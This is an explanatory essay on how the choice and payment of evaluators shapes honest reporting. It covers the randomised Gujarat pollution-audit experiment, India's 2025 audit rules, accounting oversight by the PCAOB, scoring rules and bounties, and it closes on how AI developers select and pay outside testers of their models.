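A regulator can assign the evaluator and pay the fee from a fund that the evaluated party doesn't control. The evaluated party then can't shop for a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. Four economists tested this remedy on evaluators who measured pollution from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment is unusually informative because they could compare the evaluators' reports with a second measurement of the same pollution.

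### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Farmers sued the Gujarat government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

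The court had tried to prevent abuse. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, and an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

Still, hardly anyone trusted the reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and that some reports cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile mill cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. Officials only skimmed the reports, and the industry went to court to get the audits abolished because the board did nothing with them.

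### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Duflo and colleagues had other technicians measure dust at the same plants. Only 19% of their readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

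The second set of readings did not bunch just below the limit, as it would have if plants had spent just enough on filters to meet the limit, or if officials had set the limit to suit what plants already emitted. Plants could also have run their filters only on audit days, because auditors came by appointment and the technicians came unannounced. This is harder to rule out and may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to have put so many of the auditors' readings just under the limit.

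The technicians also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who invents a number has no particular reason to make it very low for a clean plant, and a figure slightly under the limit attracts no attention.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

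In the new arrangement, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. Auditors had volunteered for the scheme, and each audit firm received plants in proportion to its number of qualified teams. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. The fee came from a central fund that the researchers had raised, so the plant had no say over it.

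The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges weren't competing with the auditors for business, because the rules reserved audits of these plants for private firms. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when one would come.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the change did not raise the total bill.

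Duflo and colleagues argue that each of these measures depends on the others. If nobody checks an auditor's work, he can keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If his work is back-checked but plants still choose whom to hire, he still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the cost of sampling.

### How much more honest the reports became

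At the end of the second year, the researchers arranged back-checks at plants in both groups. They hadn't warned auditors that plants under the old system might be back-checked, and they used the results only for research. The table compares what auditors reported with what technicians measured in the back-checks. The figures for all pollutants are derived from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New arrangement: auditors | New arrangement: back-checks |
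|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%. Auditors' readings had averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new arrangement removed more than two-thirds of that gap. Some false reporting continued, as the dust readings show.

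### The contract and the auditor

Better auditors might have volunteered for the new arrangement, which would make it look more effective than it was. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that these firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new arrangement.

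Differences in honesty or skill between firms can't explain this result. Nor can the extra income or the knowledge that researchers were watching, because either should have affected all of a firm's reports. A firm could have sent its most careful team wherever it expected back-checks, but that would have been a response to the contract. The comparison is less certain when limited to readings with a matching back-check. In those readings, the same firms' underreporting shrank by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

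Self-deception of the kind that Moore and colleagues studied can't explain much of what happened in Gujarat, because auditors reported results for samples they never took and so couldn't have sincerely misread them.

### Which part did the work

The researchers didn't have enough plants to test each part separately, so the experiment shows only that the whole package worked. Two other results give some evidence about the individual parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected back-check at one of their clients.

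Both clues suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, though the researchers randomised neither change. The experiment provides no direct evidence that random assignment or a common pool would work without those checks and rewards. A regulator that copies only those two parts is relying on the theory, which is sound within its limits, rather than on the 80% figure.

### Pollution and costs

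About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants that had been under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, does not show this difference because it gives a single figure of 28% for air and water pollutants together.

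The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time when inspectors found it at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over.

The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

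The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at $7,300. Even if the benefit estimate is several times too high, the true benefit would still exceed the estimated cost. But the cost estimate includes only the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, not the expense of running it, and the researchers call the numbers "far from definitive".

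### Where the result may not apply

The case for copying the Gujarat reform is strongest for laboratory readings and safety inspections, because back-checks need something that two people can measure independently. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later, but nobody can check a new bond rating that quickly, and a second opinion on a merger is another judgment rather than a measurement.

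The board could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that filed audits and cited about a quarter for violations. Where a regulator never acts, accurate reports might not change what anyone does. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

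About 30% of the plants filed no report in a typical year. The two groups filed at similar rates, so missing reports probably don't explain the difference between them. However, assigning auditors at random does not stop a plant from keeping its auditor out.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost anything would have been better, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The point about novelty is fair, and it seems to conflict with the researchers' remark that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor. But Gujarat's old system was a realistic comparison, because companies all over the world choose and pay their own auditors, and the experiment measured how misleading the resulting reports can be.

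### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved a reform in 2012 that included random assignment, fixed fees and on-site rechecks by academics, but not pay for accuracy. The reform also needed the High Court's approval, so it didn't begin until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software introduced statewide that March assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors have any choice in the assignment. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit.

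J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported at the time that the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that by 2019 officials were still only reading the reports at their desks. A former official said the board had gone ahead with the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie helped pay for the original study and had some reason to present the study's influence favourably, which makes this admission more credible.

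India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the new audit reports, from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Performance Audit Report of "Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat"* states that only six of them assessed how much air pollution the plant emitted. The sample is small, and omitting an assessment is different from reporting a false reading. Still, one would expect careless work from auditors who have a guaranteed fee and face no rechecks on site. Gujarat left out the parts of the package for which the experiment offers separate evidence, so we can learn little about the package as a whole from the reform's success or failure.

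Other regulators have shown interest in the experiment, but most have not copied it. According to 3ie, the pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations but changed nothing. Neither state had private auditors to assign, and plants there certified their own compliance once a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in guidance to its regulators.

Gujarat has since come to rely partly on instruments that send live readings of dust from the chimney, and it used them to run a market in emission permits in Surat. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants outside it. The readings don't depend on an auditor who wants to please a client, although someone still has to make sure that the plant hasn't tampered with the instrument.

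### India's national rules

India adopted random assignment nationally in August 2025. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) create a register of auditors and require that they be assigned to projects at random. An auditor may not examine a project if it wrote the project's environmental impact assessment.

The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for a central or pooled fee and for regulators to repeat some audits. The rules have a designated agency monitor auditors but don't say how many reports it should recheck. They also allow auditors to do audits "upon assignment by the project proponent",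 meaning the company itself. Unless the guidelines limit this clause, it could let companies keep choosing their own auditors for some purposes.

If a government official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's prevails. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, two law students object that this makes private audits advisory. An official's inspection could correct a bribed auditor's report, much as a back-check would. But a company could also try to influence the official, who needs only written reasons and a senior civil servant's approval to override the auditor. The students' stronger objection is that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, so outsiders can't compare the two findings.

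In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme for five years. In June the environment minister promoted the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). But the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* lists the application forms for auditors as "available soon", so it is too early to judge how well the scheme works.

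### Inspections of factories that supply global brands

Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass private inspections for child labour, excessive hours and unsafe buildings. Either the brand or the factory pays the inspector. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these inspections in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

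The finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment but is weaker evidence, because factories were not randomly assigned to pay for their own inspections. A well-run factory may be more willing to pay for a report it can show to several brands, and it would have fewer violations to find. In Gujarat, the back-checks showed whether the plants were clean or the auditors were lenient.

A similar doubt applies to repeat visits, since a factory may have fixed the problems that an inspector found the first time. But together the results suggest that who pays isn't all that matters, because the team's training and its history with the factory also made a difference. Having the brand pay also doesn't guarantee a strict inspection, because a brand that depends on a cheap supplier may prefer not to learn of problems with the factory's fire exits.

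### What a common pool can and cannot do

Pooled funding breaks the link between an auditor's report and the auditor's payment. Suppose 100 plants each pay $1,000 a year into a fund that pays the auditors. A plant with a bad report owes the same as any other and can't punish its auditor by withholding the money. But if the plants jointly control the fund, they can still favour auditors who are lenient with everybody. Contributions therefore have to be compulsory, and whoever manages the fund shouldn't answer to the companies that pay into it.

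A common pool does little good if the evaluated party still picks the evaluator. As Duflo and colleagues note, plants would keep shopping for favourable auditors even if somebody else paid. If the regulator chooses the auditor and sets the fee, who pays matters much less. Gujarat's present system relies on these two controls. A plant might still delay payment or secretly pay extra, and a pool would prevent only the delay.

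A compulsory pool could also solve the copying problem that makes it hard to sell bond ratings to investors. In the earlier example of a $100,000 rating that 200 investors wanted, a levy of $500 on each would cover the cost, and nobody could avoid the charge by getting the rating from a friend. But someone has to decide which ratings the pool should buy and at what price, and investors can't refuse to pay for a bad one. Proposals to fund tests of AI models from a pool face the same difficulty.

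### Objections to random assignment

A randomly chosen evaluator may not know the business. This matters little for textile mills, where every auditor takes the same samples, but much more for a bank's accounts. In the earlier example of a $3 million audit, each change of auditor cost the two sides $2.2 million. Assigning a new auditor every five years instead of every year would reduce the average cost of these changes from $2.2 million to $440,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason. Because the client can't end a fixed term early, it can also protect the auditor's independence, provided the auditor doesn't hope to sell the client consulting work afterwards.

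The regulator can also limit the draw to evaluators with the right skills, as Gujarat did by using only certified firms. If very few people are qualified, however, they are likely to know the companies they evaluate and may hope to work for one of them later, and random assignment can't remove those ties.

Companies may also object to showing trade secrets to someone they didn't choose. A duty of confidentiality covers most of this concern, and a company could have the right to reject an evaluator who works for a competitor, but it should have to give a reason that the regulator accepts. A company that can reject one of three evaluators without explanation will reject the strictest, if it knows which one that is. An evaluator drawn at random from the other two will then be too lenient by 0.42 standard deviations on average, the same bias as when a bond issuer publishes the best two of three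 ratings.

Confidentiality can also go too far. India's rules require auditors to keep all information about a project strictly confidential, including information about a factory's wastewater, which matters to its neighbours in a way that its trade secrets do not.

The most serious objection is that evaluators who receive work by lottery have no reason to do it well. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system, so letting plants choose their auditors had at least one benefit. Random assignment removes this reward for accuracy along with the reward for leniency, which leaves auditors in much the same position as Prendergast's adviser on a flat fee. The regulator can restore the reward for accuracy by giving more plants in the next draw to the auditors whose readings came closest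 to the back-checks. The researchers in Gujarat gave each firm plants in proportion to its number of teams, and a formula could weight accuracy just as easily. This requires back-checks, because without them the regulator would have no record of accuracy.

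## Paying for accuracy, inspecting the evaluators and making them liable

Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings were close to someone else's measurements of the same smoke. But a credit rating or safety opinion is an estimate of probability, and one outcome can't show that an estimate of 70% was wrong. A suitable payment formula can still make the honest estimate pay best.

### A payment formula for honest estimates

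Suppose an evaluator reports a probability, r, that a product is safe. Later everyone learns the truth, x, which is 1 if the product was safe and 0 if it wasn't. The evaluator's pay, in thousands of dollars, is

1 − (r − x)².

If he believes the chance is 70% and says so, he can expect

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79,

or $790. Reporting 80% would earn him $780 on average, and reporting 100% only $700. A report costs him, on average, the square of its distance from his belief, so honesty pays best whatever he believes. Economists call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

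Paying for accuracy encourages honest reports only if the evaluator cares just about his average pay, as *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) points out. Someone who dislikes risk will report a figure nearer 50%, because that makes his pay steadier. For example, if his satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, he will report about 65% when he believes 70%.

Outside rewards do more damage. If someone who wants a favourable report also pays the evaluator k × r, the evaluator's best report is his belief plus k/2. When k is 0.2, an evaluator who believes 70% reports 80%, which costs him $10 in accuracy pay but earns him $20 more from the outside payer. Doubling the accuracy pay would halve the shift to five points, but no finite payment would remove it.

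*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to cancel the outside reward instead. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, and the forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall she would otherwise rent. Suppose her limit is 50%, the forecaster's accuracy pay follows the formula above, and a booking is worth $40 to him. He will exaggerate whenever he believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, because raising his report by up to 20 points costs him at most $40. The mayor can prevent this by paying him $40 whenever she chooses the park.

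The equivalent for an auditor would be compensation for every client it loses by reporting honestly. A regulator would have to know how much each client is worth to its auditor, and any error in that estimate would leave some bias. In the earlier example with k, a client who deducts $150 × r when the true outside reward is $200 × r still gets a report 2.5 points too high.

### Rare, late and hidden outcomes

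Even when no one else rewards a false report, paying for accuracy gives only a weak incentive to report honestly if the event is rare. Suppose a bond has a 3% chance of defaulting and a rating agency reports 1%. That error of two percentage points lowers the agency's average score by 0.0004 of the maximum. If a perfect score pays $100,000, the agency loses only $40 on average by understating the risk.

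Another proper scoring rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to what happened. If both rules pay the same amount more for a perfect forecast than for a guess of 50%, the logarithmic rule raises the agency's average loss from $40 to about $475. But an evaluator who reports a zero chance of something that then happens owes an infinite sum, so nobody can apply the rule in full.

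Investors need a long time to detect the leniency from the agency's track record. Among 100 such bonds, three should default on average, but there is about a one-in-five chance that no more than one will, which would make the agency's 1% look right. That calculation assumes defaults are independent, but they cluster in recessions, so investors learn even less from 100 bonds.

Delaying the payment for accuracy makes the distortion worse, because the reward for a favourable report usually arrives immediately. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $1,000 in 20 years is worth $149 today. The evaluator who shifted his report by ten points would now want to shift it by 67, so he reports the maximum, 100%.

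When a warning stops a merger or keeps a product off the market, no one observes the outcome it predicted. An evaluator who is paid only once the outcome is known earns nothing for such a warning, but earns at least $750 on average for an honest estimate on a product that goes on sale. Paying for accuracy is therefore much better suited to chimney readings and quarterly forecasts than to judgements about rare disasters.

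### Paying for silence

The evaluated party may also offer the evaluator more than the user does. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, by Jean Tirole, models collusion with an evaluator who sometimes finds proof of a fault and can hide the proof but not invent it. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $500,000, so the company will pay up to that much for silence. The payment has to stay secret, perhaps disguised as later consulting work, so assume each dollar is worth only 60 cents to the evaluator. A reward of just over $300,000 for reporting the fault would then be worth more to the evaluator than any bribe the company would pay.

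If one company in ten has such a fault, the rewards cost an average of $30,000 per audit. The regulator could also reduce the fine, which would make the evaluator's silence worth less to the company but give the company less reason to avoid the fault. If the evaluator can invent evidence, a large reward also gives him a reason to threaten honest companies.

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), add a second auditor who costs more but doesn't collude, and whom the regulator doesn't have to send every time. Suppose he costs $40,000 a visit and always finds the fault, and the regulator sends him to a share s of audits, after any bribe has changed hands. The company will pay less for silence that may not last, so its bribe is worth at most $300,000 × (1 − s) to the original auditor. If he takes it, he expects to lose s times the penalty for concealment.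 The table shows how often the regulator has to send the second auditor.

| Penalty for concealing a fault | Share of audits to check | Cost of checking, per audit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 75% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 50% | $20,000 |
| $900,000 | 25% | $10,000 |
| $2.7 million | 10% | $4,000 |

When penalties are heavy, checking costs much less than rewards. If the penalty is only $100,000, perhaps because the auditor owns little more than that, checking costs as much as rewards. Kofman and Lawarrée showed in 1996 that a second auditor can help even if he too would take a bribe. If he earns a reward for exposing the first, each has a reason to betray the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

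### Advisers paid to disagree

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole instead defend arrangements in which each adviser openly works for one side, as the two lawyers in a trial do.

Suppose a regulator may tighten a limit on a chemical, relax it or leave it alone. One search might find evidence for tightening the limit, and another might find evidence for relaxing it. Each search costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds half the time. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the limit stays. The regulator can't see how hard anyone searched, and can base pay only on the final decision.

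A single investigator will never do both searches. The limit changes half the time whether the investigator does one search or two, because the second is as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one. No bonus can therefore make the second search worth the extra $1,000 of effort, and an investigator with a bonus for changing the limit who did find both pieces of evidence would want to hide one. Two advocates, each paid a little over $4,000 if the decision goes their way, will each do one search, because each wins one time in four and the average payment just covers the $1,000 cost.

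If the regulator could pay for evidence directly, at $2,000 for each piece, one investigator would be enough. The argument for advocates is therefore strongest where the decision can be observed but the quality of the research can't. Using advocates also requires both sides to have money and access to evidence. Rival lawyers can both question a witness, but only the company can open its books, and the neighbours of a factory may not be able to afford a chemist.

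Opposing experts can also offset each other's bias. The forensic psychologists, for example, leaned towards whichever side they thought had hired them. If the two sides' biases are equal, a court can cancel them by averaging the two scores, but a court that hears only one expert is left with that expert's full bias.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States relies on something close to Kofman and Lawarrée's second auditor for company accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to replace a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them. Public companies fund it through compulsory fees, so its inspectors, unlike the auditors, are paid from a common pool.

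Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the files. Their most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right.

In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 930 audits, and more than 8,400 companies paid its fees, so it checked very roughly one in nine audits. At that rate, the penalty needed to deter concealment in the example above would be about $2.4 million, assuming inspectors always find what the auditor hid.

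Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If they did, share prices should move further in response to a given gap between a company's announced profit and analysts' forecasts. Gipper and colleagues measured this movement over the three days around each announcement. They compared clients of the large American audit firms with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the early inspections didn't cover. Among small audit firms, they compared those inspected early in the three-year rollout with those inspected later.

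After inspections began, prices responded almost 20% more strongly to the same surprise at clients of the large firms, and significantly more strongly at clients of the small ones. Other reforms arrived around the same time, but the effect was stronger among companies exempt from the main new rule on internal controls, and it wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients. This is good evidence that investors' trust increased, but weaker evidence that the audits improved, since an inspection that changes little can still reassure investors.

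Other studies look at what auditors did. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies, auditors criticised more clients' internal controls, including those of clients whose accounts did contain misstatements. Audit fees also rose. Among foreign auditors of US-listed companies, those open to PCAOB inspection issued more going-concern opinions than those that weren't, a difference that appeared only after inspections began. Auditors who had only become more cautious would also issue more warnings, so the finding about misstated accounts is more persuasive evidence that inspections made audits more accurate.

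### American oversight in 2026

An inspector deters auditors only while it is willing to report what it finds. The PCAOB's future has been in doubt since 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC and ended its fees. The Senate dropped the plan after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*).

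The SEC, which appoints the board, has since replaced all but one of its members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) put the board's 2026 budget at $362.1 million.

Christina Ho, a board member until January 2026, wants Congress to abolish the PCAOB by folding it into the SEC within three years. The journalist Soyoung Ho (2026) summarises her case in *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. She says the board's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that its inspectors often recorded deficiencies because auditors couldn't prove they had followed a procedure, even when they had reached the right conclusion. She also says about 27% of its enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 concerned minor violations.

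According to Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, opponents of a merger reply that China is unlikely to let the SEC continue the PCAOB's inspections there, and that the cost would move from companies to taxpayers. A smaller budget would probably weaken the inspections, though moving the inspectors to the SEC needn't. In 2025 the SEC asked for an extra $100 million to take over the work, less than a third of what the PCAOB spends, though the SEC's chair expected to ask for more.

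Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that better auditing can explain such a sudden fall. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four rate in 2025 would have been 14% to 17%.

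A firm sees its draft report and can ask the PCAOB to remove findings, or ask the SEC to review them, and the law keeps both processes secret. The four reports are dated between 21 May and 22 July, with Ernst & Young's the latest. A year earlier, all four had the same date. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the board to drop some findings, though he admits this is speculation. He also notes that the board's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from Ernst & Young, and asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

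Kramer puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at one in 14,000. But that calculation assumes a random sample, and Logothetis himself calls the PCAOB's sample "non-statistical". If inspectors chose easier audits in 2025, the rate would fall even if the auditors' work hadn't changed and there had been no interference from above. The figures would be much easier to interpret if the PCAOB published how inspectors choose audits and examined a random share of audits each year, as Gujarat's back-checks did.

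Logothetis, however, wants the board's inspections to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, with individual files mainly serving to confirm how the system works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. He has said this could mean looking at more files in some cases. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback*, reports that nobody yet knows whether the total will rise or fall. A sound system prevents more bad audits than any inspector can catch. But a firm with excellent procedures on paper can still give in to one important client, and the evidence will be in that client's file.

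In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended quality-control standard in November, to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August the board said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board is still pursuing enforcement, and has announced five new units for investigating auditors (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

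### Bans on consulting for audit clients

Inspection raises the chance that shading is exposed, and a ban on consulting reduces what the auditor can lose by being honest. In the earlier example, a ban would cut the loss needed to deter shading from $50 million to $20 million, but an honest auditor could still lose the audit fee.

The European Union bans auditors from selling many non-audit services to their audit clients and, since 2016, has capped fees for most of the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years. With Enron's audit fee at $25 million, this cap would have let Andersen sell Enron up to $17.5 million of permitted services a year.

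The weak average link between consulting fees and bad audits doesn't settle whether such bans are worthwhile. Studies of American companies after 2002 cover only the services that remained legal, so they provide little evidence about the services that Congress banned.

### Changing the auditor on a schedule

Mandatory rotation gives the auditor less future income to protect. The audit client worth $2 million in the earlier example is worth about $630,000 when four years remain before rotation, and nothing in the final year. The next auditor also reads the files and may expose any favour done for the client.

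American law requires the lead audit partner to step down after five years but lets the firm stay. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses confidential PCAOB data to study the effects from 2008 to 2014. The sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audits didn't get worse the longer a partner stayed, and there was little evidence that new partners brought a fresh look. Audits took more hours after a change but fees fell, so firms seem to have absorbed the cost of learning the client's business.

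It is unsurprising that changing partners brought no benefit, since the new partner belongs to the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. Similarly, Spanish companies got more favorable opinions by changing firms but not by changing partners. The finding is therefore little evidence about the effect of rotating whole firms, which the EU generally requires after ten years.

Changing audit firms removes more of the conflict of interest than changing partners, but it also loses more expertise. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that changing firms was more disruptive than compulsory changes of partner and more likely to affect quality. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client. That could be because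 companies with something to hide look for a new auditor, which wouldn't explain fraud after a compulsory change. But the new auditor would still know just as little about the business.

In the earlier example of a $3 million audit, rotation every ten years would cost the two sides $220,000 a year, slightly more than the yearly profit that creates the conflict.

### Making auditors pay for investors' losses

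Liability increases what an auditor loses if exposed, which is the other half of DeAngelo's condition. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* examined 34,559 client-years from 2005 to 2019. A greater risk of lawsuits and more inspection findings were each associated with better audits, but the association with lawsuit risk was weaker where inspectors had found more deficiencies. If the relationship is causal, lawsuits and inspections partly substitute for each other, and audit quality would depend more on lawsuits if inspections were weakened. Because past failures bring both lawsuits and inspection findings, the study can't fully separate the effect of the threat of punishment from that of a firm's efforts to recover from a bad year.

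Heavier damages can make warnings less useful. Suppose an auditor loses $1 million in business by issuing a going-concern warning, and owes investors $20 million if a client fails without one. It will warn whenever it puts the chance of failure above 5%. If the damages rise to $50 million, it will warn whenever the chance is above 2%, and investors will see warnings about so many sound companies that they stop paying attention.

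Damages also can't exceed what the firm can pay. After Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms, a court or regulator might hesitate to destroy another. Insurance can cover claims that a firm couldn't, and an insurer that charges careless firms more has a reason to inspect the firms it covers. This is one argument for proposals to require AI developers to carry insurance.

### Bounties for finding faults

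A bounty reverses the usual incentive by paying for bad news. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A company that has bought its auditor's silence then has to buy the silence of everyone else who knows, because a junior member of the audit team who has seen the file could earn $1 million or more from a $10 million penalty.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the prospect of payment leads more employees to report fraud.

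Bounties work less well for routine testing. If every fault pays $500, a tester who could spend a week finding either one serious fault or twenty trivial ones will choose the trivial ones and earn $10,000 instead of $500. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. Paying more for serious faults helps, but if the sponsor decides which faults are serious, it saves money and embarrassment by calling a fault minor.

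A tester paid by bounty earns nothing if he finds no flaws, however carefully he looked. With a $10,000 bounty and a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a search is worth up to $3,000 of effort. If the product improves and the chance falls to 1%, the search is worth at most $100. Testers therefore largely stop searching just when a clean result would be most informative.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious fault, and that a proper search would find the fault 80% of the time. If a paid tester searches and reports nothing, the chance that the product is sound rises to 83%. If there is only a one-in-four chance that any bounty hunter looked, the absence of a report raises it only to 56%. A sponsor can make sure someone looks by paying a fixed fee for a documented search, whatever it finds, and adding a bounty for serious faults.

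## How AI developers choose, pay and admit their evaluators

Even if evaluators earn a fixed fee for a documented search, someone still has to choose them, pay them and give them access to the product. When the product is an advanced AI model, its developer usually controls at least two of these steps, and often all three.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have for years let outsiders test some of their models shortly before release. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors who work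 inside some banks, although a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors.

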